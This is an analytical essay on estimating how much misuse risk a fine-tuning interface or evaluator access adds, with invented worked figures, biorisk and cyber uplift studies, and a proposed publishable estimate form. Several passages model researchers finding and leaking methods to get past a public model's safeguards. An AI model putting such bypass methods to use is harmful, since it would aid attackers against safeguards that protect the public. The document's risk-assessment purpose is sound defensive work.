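For the fine-tuning interface, suppose a benchmark of that step shows that a fine-tuned model gives the right advice 90% of the time and the best alternative does so 60% of the time. If 41% of people with the right advice then succeed at the bench, and nobody with the wrong advice does, the success rates for the step are about 37% and 25%. If the rest of the attack succeeds 20% of the time, the rates for the whole attack are about 7.4% and 4.9%. The 30-point difference on the benchmark becomes a 2.5-point difference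 in successful attacks. The developer can update the 90% and the 60% automatically whenever someone releases a new model, but the other two figures have to come from studies of people. The 41% is an upper estimate from 29 volunteers in one laboratory in 2025, and the 20% is invented because no trial has followed people through a whole attack.

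## A worked estimate for a fine-tuning interface given to vetted researchers

Suppose the developer plans to give the fine-tuning interface to 200 vetted researchers for a year. It wants to estimate how much this access would add to the risk of one kind of attack, which would do about $500 million of damage each time it succeeded. All the inputs are invented, so the example shows only how the calculation works.

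| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year by the approved researchers | 0.02 |
| Attempts per year through stolen accounts | 0.01 |
| Success rate with the interface | 3% |
| Success rate with the best open-weight model | 2% |
| Success rate with no AI | 0.5% |

A figure of 0.02 attempts per year means one attempt every 50 years from the whole group, or one researcher in 10,000 making an attempt each year. Misuse by researchers and theft of accounts together produce 0.03 attempts per year, and the interface raises the success rate by 1 percentage point over the open model:

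0.03 × (3% − 2%) = 0.0003 added successes per year

The interface adds an expected 0.0003 successful attacks per year, or one about every 3,300 years, which amounts to $150,000 per year in expected damage. Compared with no AI, the increase is 0.03 × 2.5%, or 0.00075 attacks per year, but refusing the interface would prevent only 0.0003 of that.

The interface could also add risk if a researcher used it to find a way past the public model's safeguards and the method leaked. Suppose outsiders make 10 attempts per year and have a 1% chance of getting a usable method. Suppose also that the method works all year and raises their success rate by the same 1 percentage point. Assuming the same increase is cautious, since outsiders would get the method but not the interface.

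10 × 1% × 1% = 0.001 added successes per year

The leak therefore adds more than three times as much risk as misuse by researchers and theft combined. A leak is unlikely, but it would help with 10 attempts at once. The total risk from all three is 0.0013 successes per year, or $650,000 in expected annual damage. A developer that considered only the researchers' honesty and the security of their passwords would miss about three-quarters of that risk.

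### Attempts that happen only because of the interface

The calculation so far assumes that people would make the same number of attempts without the interface. But a thief might break into an account only because it offers fine-tuning, and a researcher might be tempted by a tool that is already at hand. Suppose a tenth of the 0.03 attempts would not otherwise have occurred:

- With the interface: 0.03 × 3% = 0.0009
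- Without it: 0.027 × 2% = 0.00054

The difference is 0.00036 instead of 0.0003. An attempt that happens only because of the interface adds the full 3% chance of success, three times what the interface adds to an attempt that would have happened anyway.

This effect could be much larger after a leak. If news of the method raised the number of public attempts from 10 to 15, the expected successes in that year would rise from 0.2 to 0.45. Multiplying that increase of 0.25 by the 1% chance of a leak gives 0.0025 expected additional successes per year, compared with 0.001 if the number of attempts stayed the same.

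*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) contains the closest published parallel to our estimate, and it includes this effect. The report covers attacks by one to five people who make a virus and cause an epidemic. It multiplies six quantities: the number of people with a given education, the share who could make the virus, the share nobody would stop, the share who would try, the chance that the virus spreads, and the number of deaths. In one scenario, AI enables a further 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning. The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to about 1%.

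Part of that rise comes from Righetti's assumption that an easier attack would tempt more people, doubling the share of these graduates who would try from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. If that share had not changed, the chance would have risen to only about 0.7% with the report's central values. The doubling is a judgement, and very little data exists to confirm or refute it.

### Which input decides the answer

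The sums below leave out attempts caused by the interface, to keep the arithmetic simple. The total is then the number of attempts that benefit multiplied by the rise in their success rate:

(0.02 + 0.01 + 10 × 1%) × (3% − 2%) = 0.13 × 1% = 0.0013

The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The ranges are also invented, except the one for success with the interface, which reflects what a trial could establish. With 430 people per group and true success rates of 2% and 3%, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to +3 points. An attacker can ignore a useless interface, so the range in the table starts at no difference.

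| Input | Central value | Range | Added successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts by researchers | 0.02 | 0.002 to 0.2 | 0.0011 to 0.0031 |
| Attempts through stolen accounts | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.0012 to 0.0022 |
| Public attempts | 10 | 3 to 30 | 0.0006 to 0.0033 |
| Chance of a leak | 1% | 0.1% to 10% | 0.0004 to 0.0103 |
| Success with the interface | 3% | 2% to 5% | 0 to 0.0039 |
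| Success with the best open model | 2% | 1% to 3% | 0 to 0.0026 |

The chance of a leak affects the estimate most. Suppose the developer will accept at most $1 million per year in added damage, which corresponds to 0.002 successes. The central estimate is below this limit, but would exceed it if the chance of a leak were above 1.7%. Attempts by researchers would have to rise from 0.02 to more than 0.09 to have the same effect. The developer would therefore learn more from studying how methods leak than from refining its estimate of how many researchers are malicious.

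Whether the interface adds any risk depends on the success rate of the best open model. Once that rate reaches 3%, the interface gives attackers no extra help and the total falls to zero, with two exceptions. If a tenth of the 0.03 attempts per year happen only because of the interface, they still add 0.00009 successes per year. And if attackers can combine the better open model with the interface, the success rate with the interface will rise too. Compared with having no AI, misuse and theft would still add 0.00075 successes per year.

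Varying one input at a time can miss the worst cases, which occur when several inputs are bad at once. The next table shows the estimate as the two most important inputs vary together.

| Chance of a leak | Open model succeeds 3% of the time | 2% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.0013 | 0.0026 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.0103 | 0.0206 |

If all nine cases are equally likely, the average is 0.004 successes per year, or $2 million in damage. That is three times the central estimate and twice the limit, even though six of the nine cases are below the limit, because a few bad cases raise the average a great deal. Expected harm is this average, so a developer that puts its best guess for every input into the formula will tend to underestimate the risk when the uncertainty is a factor of ten in each direction.

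With more inputs, analysts use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input from its range and calculates the result, many thousands of times. Righetti's simulations show that inputs can strongly reinforce each other. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 per year when only the share of science graduates who could make a virus was raised to 10%, and below 33,000 when only the share willing to try was raised to one in a million. When both were raised, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 per year.

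A simulation can still go wrong if it draws each input independently, because the inputs may be related. An unusually powerful method, for example, might both help attackers more and spread faster. If only the three cases on the diagonal of our table could occur, from 0 in the top left to 0.0206 in the bottom right, the average would be 0.0073 instead of 0.004. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this problem. Most current models treat inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. Modelling the connections is laborious, because five inputs form 10 pairs and ten form 45, which is a good reason to use as few inputs as we do.

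### Adding logging, repairs and time limits

A safeguard changes one or more of the estimate's inputs. Suppose the developer logs all user activity and catches half the attackers before the interface has helped them. The caught attackers go back to the open model and succeed 2% of the time, so the average success rate falls from 3% to 2.5%. Logging doesn't reduce the risk from knowledge that an honest researcher passes on. The developer could limit that risk by repairing the public model within three months of a leak, so the method helps with 2.5 attempts instead of 10.

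Ending access after three months would cut misuse and theft by three quarters if attempts are spread evenly over the year. It would probably reduce the chance of a leak by less, because researchers may make their main discoveries early and will remember them. The table uses a reduction of half for leaks.

| Arrangement | Misuse and theft | Leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra safeguards | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.0013 |
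| Logging | 0.00015 | 0.001 | 0.00115 |
| Repair within three months | 0.0003 | 0.00025 | 0.00055 |
| Logging and repair | 0.00015 | 0.00025 | 0.0004 |
| Access for three months only | 0.000075 | 0.0005 | 0.000575 |

Logging alone reduces the total by only about 12%, though many developers would think of it first. It helps more if the developer also reads the logs to learn which methods the researchers have found and fixes those weaknesses before anything leaks.

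### Where real inputs could come from

The developer can use its own records to estimate how often researchers attempt misuse, but a clean record is only weak evidence that the rate is low. If no misuse occurs in n researcher-years, the yearly rate per researcher could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Suppose 200 researchers have had similar access for five years, or 1,000 researcher-years, without any known misuse. The true rate could still be as high as 0.3% per researcher per year, or 0.6 attempts per year from the whole group. That is 30 times the figure in our estimate and would put the total far above the limit.

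Fields with longer records can narrow the range. The Federal Select Agent Program recorded no thefts over two years, which covered about 17,500 security assessments. If each assessment stands for one person for one year, the same rule gives at most about one theft per 5,800 people per year, or 0.034 per year for 200 people. Our 0.02 is consistent with that, though the comparison is loose.

For stolen accounts, the developer can combine its login records with data on stolen passwords, then estimate how many thieves would attempt this kind of attack. The number of banned accounts gives a minimum for public attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* explains that better numbers are scarce even for ordinary cybercrime because attackers reveal little except their successes, victims hide attacks to protect their reputations, and figures more than a year old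 may no longer apply. Success rates have to come from trials and automated tests.

Nobody seems to have published a figure for the chance of a leak, but the developer could break it into parts that are easier to estimate. Suppose the 200 researchers find four serious weaknesses per year, each has a 2.5% chance of leaking, and one in ten leaked methods still works on the public model when outsiders try it. The chance of a usable leak is then about 4 × 2.5% × 10%, or 1% per year. The developer can count the weaknesses from the researchers' reports and estimate the share of leaked methods that still work by trying old methods on the current model. It would probably have to ask experts how likely each weakness is to leak.

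### What expert panels have estimated

Other industries also ask experts when they lack data. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants. The usual approach is a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, see each other's reasons, and then revise their answers.

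SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, used a version of this approach for the nine models of cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For each input, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They answered again after a group discussion. Each run of a simulation then drew all its inputs from a single expert, so that it didn't mix different experts' views. The work was slow. Nine of the 43 experts SaferAI approached agreed to take part, and each had to provide 50 estimates for a single model, of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses.

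For the other eight models, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts. On the ransomware model, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated ones. This worries us because the number of attempts is one of the inputs we most need help with.

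Expected damage was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine models, and lower in the other two. SaferAI attributes the decreases partly to the simulated experts expecting AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, and partly to their giving narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Leaving out the bad cases at the top of a range lowers the average, as it would in our nine-case table. SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

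The largest published study of this kind in biology at the time was the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from July 2025. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median answers were:

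| Condition | Yearly chance |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were closed weights with protection against jailbreaks, and a legal requirement that companies that make DNA screen customers and orders. The experts estimated that these would remove about 90% of the increase. Our developer should also ask about the same danger with and without a measure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) took this approach, asking 272 experts about 24 types of AI risk under current practice and with cost-effective extra precautions. Neither study asked about a single form of access.

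### How far to trust the guesses

Experts can be badly wrong even about events that researchers can check. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial of novices before Active Site published them.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
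| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected AI to add 15 points, but the trial found no significant difference. The virologists knew the most about the work and did worst, though the groups were small, so the ranking may be partly luck. This is a reason to include skilled forecasters in the panel for our estimate and to start with some questions that have known answers, so the developer can see whose guesses deserve more weight.

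Experts do not always err towards alarm. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study thought AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the participants' answers implied a yearly risk of 1.5% once AI reached that level. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel later that year about a similar outbreak, the median was still 0.3%. The panels had different members, so the answers are not necessarily contradictory, but the gap suggests that people may not stand by their forecasts about a hypothetical capability once it exists.

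The median also hides wide disagreement. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Learning the trial's results and each other's forecasts brought the panel's answers closer together, and the median fell to 0.2%. This agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy, since people can converge on a wrong number. Righetti's estimate has a similar weakness. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed it and arrived at similar medians, but they had first read a draft containing Righetti's own figures.

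Events this rare give experts almost no feedback. If the true risk of an epidemic is 0.3% per year, there is a 97% chance that a decade will pass without one. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. We would therefore learn very little from ten years without an epidemic about which panel member was right. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), cybersecurity experts can at least consult decades of incident records, whereas biology panels must reason about attacks that have never happened.

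Some critics think that elaborate models make this worse. In a discussion of SaferAI's work, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one commenter guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than building up an estimate from smaller parts. Righetti tried both. He showed reviewers what their inputs implied, then asked for an overall judgement. Several reviewers changed the result, but the model was generally a good approximation. Using both methods also seems sensible when estimating the chance of a leak, because a large gap between the two answers would show the developer that the experts had left something out or misunderstood a question.

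Even a poor estimate can help a developer choose between measures. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may give different estimates of the damage and still rank the same precautions in the same order. In our example, if the chance of a leak is above 0.2%, repairing leaks within three months prevents more harm than logging. Two experts who put that chance at 0.5% and 10% would disagree about whether to open the interface, but both should want the developer to prepare for quick repairs first.

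## Why access policies rarely publish such estimates, and how they could

The estimate for the fine-tuning interface needed a named affordance, an actor, a baseline and numbers. Developers that give outsiders special access usually publish only the affordance. As a result, researchers who fail to get access can't check the developer's reasoning, and neither can people who suspect the developer has granted too much.

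### What published access terms contain

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will study its models from inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of one agreement in unusual detail. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, gets six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Its staff can read the models' raw written reasoning, transcripts of earlier tests and safety documents. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each person, and may screen them for security or confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest.

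These terms name several affordances but don't describe who might misuse them, what that person could do without them, or how much the access adds to any risk. The screening suggests that OpenAI has thought about leaks, but a reader can't tell whether the company puts the chance of misuse at one in a hundred or one in a million.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the whole programme, including protocols for a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution and cooling-off periods. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's rule that assessors receive access "based on what each evaluation needs". This rule is a sensible way to decide what would be useful, but it doesn't cover what a developer should do when a useful affordance is also dangerous.

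The general standards have the same gap. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, calls for "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever the evaluators are testing. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither document sets out the full range of access methods with the benefits and risks of each. Charnock and colleagues describe the methods much more fully in their own levels, AL1 to AL3, but match the levels to how much evaluators need to learn. They suggest that AL1 might suit a minor update and AL3 a model with a sudden jump in capabilities. The deepest access would then go to the most capable models, for which an estimate of misuse risk matters most.

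*How Does Access Impact Risk?*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, compares categories of risk across levels of access. Drawing on six months of working groups, interviews and a survey, it concludes that the risk of malicious use rises as access increases, while the risk of reinforcing bias fluctuates. These conclusions give the direction of the change but not its size.

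| Terms or standard | Affordance | Actor | Baseline | Figure for added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Several, named | None | None | None |
| EU Code, on evaluator access | "Appropriate" access | None | None | None |
| AEF-1, on evaluator access | "Sufficient" access | None | None | None |
| IST's gradient | Levels of access | Malicious actors in general | Less access | Direction only |
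| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue test | One permissive setting | None | The same model without it | Exploits completed rise from 2.4% to 92% |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss study | A whole release | A skilled adversary | Rival open models and o3 | Differences in test scores |

The last two rows are partial counterexamples. OpenAI's figures for Daybreak Blue, its setting for vetted cyber defenders, come closest to a published uplift for a single affordance. But they don't show what a thief with a stolen login would gain over the best open-weight model. If that model, hypothetically, completed 60% of the same exploits, the thief would gain 32 percentage points instead of about 90. The gpt-oss study specifies an actor and a baseline and gives numbers, but it covers all affordances together.

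Google's exemption for trusted testers asks only for a judgement in words that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Most of these examples come from one company, and most concern professional evaluators, so they are better evidence that access policies rarely publish such estimates than that they never do. A programme open to applications from any qualified researcher or security worker might have different terms.

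### Why the numbers are missing

No developer seems to have explained why it leaves such estimates out. Several obstacles are well documented, but treating any of them as the reason is an inference.

Cost is the most obvious obstacle, because a trial that could tell a 5% success rate from a 6% one would need about 8,150 people per group. Staff time is also short. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies may have few people who know how to set up safeguards for outside evaluators, and that those people may be busy. These obstacles explain the lack of precise figures, but a developer can still run its model with and without a setting on the same automated tests, as OpenAI did for Daybreak Blue. It can also publish an upper limit on the effect when it is too small to measure.

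Nobody knows how often approved researchers attempt misuse, or how often their methods leak. A developer could still publish the number of attempts it assumed and label it a guess. This would be better than publishing only the difference in success rates, which would leave out the largest part of the risk in the worked example, where a leaked method reached many attackers.

Publishing the details of an estimate could help attackers. Charnock and colleagues mention methods for getting past safeguards, weaknesses that evaluators find in classifiers, and test transcripts that might contain information about particular pathogens. These are good reasons to withhold the evidence behind an estimate, but they apply much less to the estimate itself.

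Still, thieves might use a published figure to decide which accounts to steal. If publication doubled the worked example's rate of 0.01 attempts a year through stolen accounts, it would add $150,000 a year in expected damage, which is substantial compared with the central estimate of $650,000. A wide range would probably attract fewer thieves than an exact figure, and OpenAI has already published a far more tempting number for Daybreak Blue.

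The legal risk is easier to document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. The paper adds that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A court could test a promise to keep added risk below 1 percentage point much more easily than a promise to keep it "acceptable." A developer could reduce this legal risk by publishing each estimate as a dated finding instead of a promise, although outsiders would then have less to hold it to.

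Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used terms such as "severe" without specifying how to measure them. The lack of defined limits may explain the missing estimates better than cost or legal risk does, because a company that has not set a limit has nothing to compare an estimate with. The access standards also don't call for estimates.

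Developers also grant access in bundles. Transluce gets models, raw reasoning, transcripts and documents under one agreement, so OpenAI didn't need to consider how much risk each one adds. A developer can still estimate the risk added by the whole bundle. Transluce's later requests will arrive one at a time, when the rest of its access is already in place, so the last-added figure will apply to them.

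### Secrecy in METR's assessment of Anthropic

Fear of helping rivals is the only reason a developer has publicly given for withholding risk evidence, and that case concerned research speed rather than access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

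Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to remove. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, including ones that were awkward for Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models as of mid-July were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

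The case therefore shows that secrecy can keep evidence out of a public report, but not that it must keep out the result as well. The subject was also unusually sensitive, because rivals would learn a lot from how Anthropic speeds up its research. They would learn much less from being told that a fine-tuning interface adds about 1 percentage point to an attacker's chance of success, especially if the model is on sale and they can test it themselves. For an unreleased model, even a success rate might reveal how capable the model is, so the developer would have a better reason to withhold the figure until release.

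A published result can still mislead. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was true of the central estimate but didn't show how close that estimate was to two.

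### A form that a developer could publish

A developer could publish each estimate on a single page. The page should state the form of access and its terms, the access people already have, the actor, and the actor's success rate compared with two dated baselines: a world without modern AI and the best alternative available now. It should then give the added harm as a range, the input that affects the estimate most, the quality of the evidence, and an expiry date.

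Bands that each cover a factor of ten seem about right, since the inputs are seldom known more precisely than that. The band should contain the average over the plausible cases, because using the best guess for every input tends to understate expected harm. To avoid the problem with "not yet by a factor of 2", the developer should also report the highest case it considered and its own limit. If the average is close to the edge of a band, the developer should say so. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* applies a similar principle to released weights by having developers report the uncertainty in their estimates of the remaining risk, which is greater than for a model behind a controlled interface.

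The evidence for an estimate needs a grade, for example A for a trial with people, B for automated tests of both arrangements, C for records from a similar setting and D for expert judgement. The overall grade should be that of the most important input. Otherwise, an excellent trial of a minor input could give a high grade to an estimate that depends mainly on a guess.

The worked example can supply the entries, all of them still invented. With both logging and repair within three months, the added number of successful attacks per year is:

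(0.015 + 2.5 × chance of a leak) × rise in success rate

The 0.015 comes from the 0.03 attempts by researchers and thieves, which logging halves. The 2.5 is the number of public attempts before the repair. The central values give $200,000 a year in expected damage. The average over the same nine combinations as before is about 0.0011 successes, or $540,000 in expected damage. The highest combination gives about $2.7 million.

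| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Affordance | Fine-tuning interface for 200 vetted researchers, with logging and repair within three months |
| Existing access | Filtered queries, search engines, rented computers and open-weight models |
| Actor | Someone who can train a model but could not build one this good, working through an approved account, a stolen one or a leaked method |
| Success with the interface | 3% for an attacker the developer does not catch |
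| Baseline without modern AI | 0.5%, with a reference date of January 2023 |
| Baseline with the best alternative | 2% (range 1% to 3%), using the best open-weight model in November 2026 |
| Added harm over the best alternative | $100,000 to $1 million a year on average; about $2.7 million in the highest case |
| Developer's limit | $1 million a year |
| Deciding input | Chance of a usable leak, put at 1% a year (range 0.1% to 10%) |
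| Evidence grade | D overall; B for the success rates |
| Expiry | End of February 2027 |
| Confidential annex | Test tasks, transcripts, methods for bypassing safeguards and account records, with a reviewer's public statement |

With the other inputs at their central values, the added harm would pass the limit only if the chance of a leak exceeded 7.4%. A reader who thinks researchers' methods leak more often than that can see that they disagree with the developer about this input.

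### Who checks the confidential part

Outsiders can't check the annex themselves, so they can trust the form only as much as they trust whoever reads the annex for them. Anthropic's risk reports provide a precedent for this kind of review. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found that the report's evidence was inadequate to show this and had to rely on other evidence, including its own tests. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

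As METR did, a reviewer of an access estimate should say separately whether the band is right and whether the evidence supports it. A one-word verdict such as "confirmed" would have left out most of what METR found.

The reviewer has to see enough to make those judgements. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material METR received, including an internal review of the report, some results of internal monitoring, the survey questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Publishing such a list shows readers how thorough the check was.

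Reviewers also need some protection from the company they are checking. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can state publicly if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for Apollo to explain the limits of its work. Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

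These terms leave the developer with a lot of control. OpenAI chose the four organisations, approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access. A reviewer who hopes for another invitation has a reason to soften its criticism. It would help if a regulator or an industry body chose the reviewer, though someone would still have to pay for the work.

The annex itself creates a small risk because it collects methods for defeating the safeguards. The developer should let the reviewer read it on the company's premises instead of sending out copies.

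### When to redo the estimate

An expiry date guards against changes that nobody noticed. For changes the developer makes, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes "delta evaluation triggers". Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, wrote the framework with Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models. Under their proposal, a developer re-tests the affected parts of a system, instead of relying on earlier results, after any material change in the training data, post-training methods, model architecture, tools and agent abilities, or release mode.

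Re-testing only the affected parts saves a lot of work, but a developer can easily miss some of them. In the earlier example with two affordances, fine-tuning added 1 point without tools and 4 points with them. A team that added tools and re-tested only the tools would leave fine-tuning listed on the form at 1 point, when it now adds 4. Developers should therefore re-test every affordance that might combine with the new one.

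The word "material" also gives the developer a lot of discretion. A completed form could make it more precise. In the example, the added harm would reach the $1 million limit if the rise in success grew from 1 point to 5, so the developer could promise to redo the estimate whenever a quick test shows a rise of, say, 3 points.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has triggers for testing that fit access decisions more directly. METR wrote it to illustrate how a company might follow the EU Code, and does not present it as a recommendation. The imaginary company runs lighter tests before it gives new teams access to a model or gives the model new tools. It repeats the full assessment after a material change in the model's affordances, which here also include the number of users and the model's exposure to malicious actors. An increase from 10 researchers to 200 could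 therefore be a reason to repeat the assessment, even though each researcher gets the same interface as before.

The draft also calls for a full assessment of the company's most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Six months is too long for an estimate whose baseline is the best open model, because a better one could be released in that time. Every trigger on Concordia AI and Z.ai's list is also a change in the developer's own system. A developer should add new open models, confirmed leaks and account thefts to the triggers.

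Concordia AI and Z.ai propose testing a model most intensively if it is more capable than the best closed models, and giving it a simplified evaluation if it is well below them. The same rule would keep the form manageable. A fine-tuning interface for a model weaker than several open ones may need only a few lines, provided the developer has checked that the two are not more dangerous in combination.

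Their framework also describes how Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in steps. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got access, and Z.ai published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. Each step changed the release mode, so each was a natural point for a new risk estimate, but the account doesn't include a figure for the misuse risk any step added.

### False precision and convenient refusals

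Critics could fairly object that such a form makes guesses look like measurements. A band of $100,000 to $1 million, for example, depends on the chance of a leak, which nobody has measured. In one survey, the middle half of expert answers about a man-made epidemic ranged over a factor of 200. If experts disagreed that much about leaks, the band would have to span more than a factor of 100 to reflect their disagreement, and the form might show only that the developer does not know how large the risk is.

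That would still be worth publishing, because the developer has to decide either way. Stelling and colleagues observe that companies without an explicit risk tolerance set one implicitly through the safeguards they choose, and that an implicit tolerance is hard for outsiders to examine. The same is true of access decisions. Suppose a developer with a $1 million limit refuses the fine-tuning interface because of misuse. If the other central values are right, it must believe that the chance of a leak is above 7.4%, that the interface adds more than 5 percentage points to an attacker's chances, or that a successful attack would do more than $2.5 billion of damage. Any of these could be true, but outsiders can't challenge the developer's reasoning unless it says which one it believes.

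Not every refusal implies a hidden estimate of misuse risk. A developer may turn a researcher down because its staff are busy or because it wants to protect trade secrets, without having any view about misuse. Publishing an estimate would still be useful in such cases, because if the figure were low, the developer would have to give its real reason.

More worryingly, developers might use the form to justify refusals they had already decided on, since the ranges are wide enough to allow it. A company that does not want scrutiny could put the chance of a leak at 10% and the success rate of the best open model at 1%. The estimated added harm would then be about $2.7 million a year, well over the limit, and no reviewer could prove either figure wrong.

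The best protection is to make the company use the same inputs for everyone. Charnock and colleagues mention that customers could fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o through a Microsoft cloud service. If a company sells fine-tuning to thousands of customers, it should use the same success rates in its form for them as in its form for 200 researchers, and it should explain any difference in the assumed chance of a leak. The company would then find it hard to call the interface too dangerous for vetted researchers while selling it to people it has checked less carefully.

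The argument over OpenAI's new programme shows why the reasons for access limits matter. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had pledged in September to give outside evaluators "employee-level" access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers found that the programme fell far short of this, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI may have limited access because it feared misuse, wanted to protect secrets or was being cautious in a first trial.

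Transluce has promised to publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved and declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If OpenAI gave even a one-line reason for each refusal, readers could see which refusals were based on a fear of misuse and ask for the estimate behind them.
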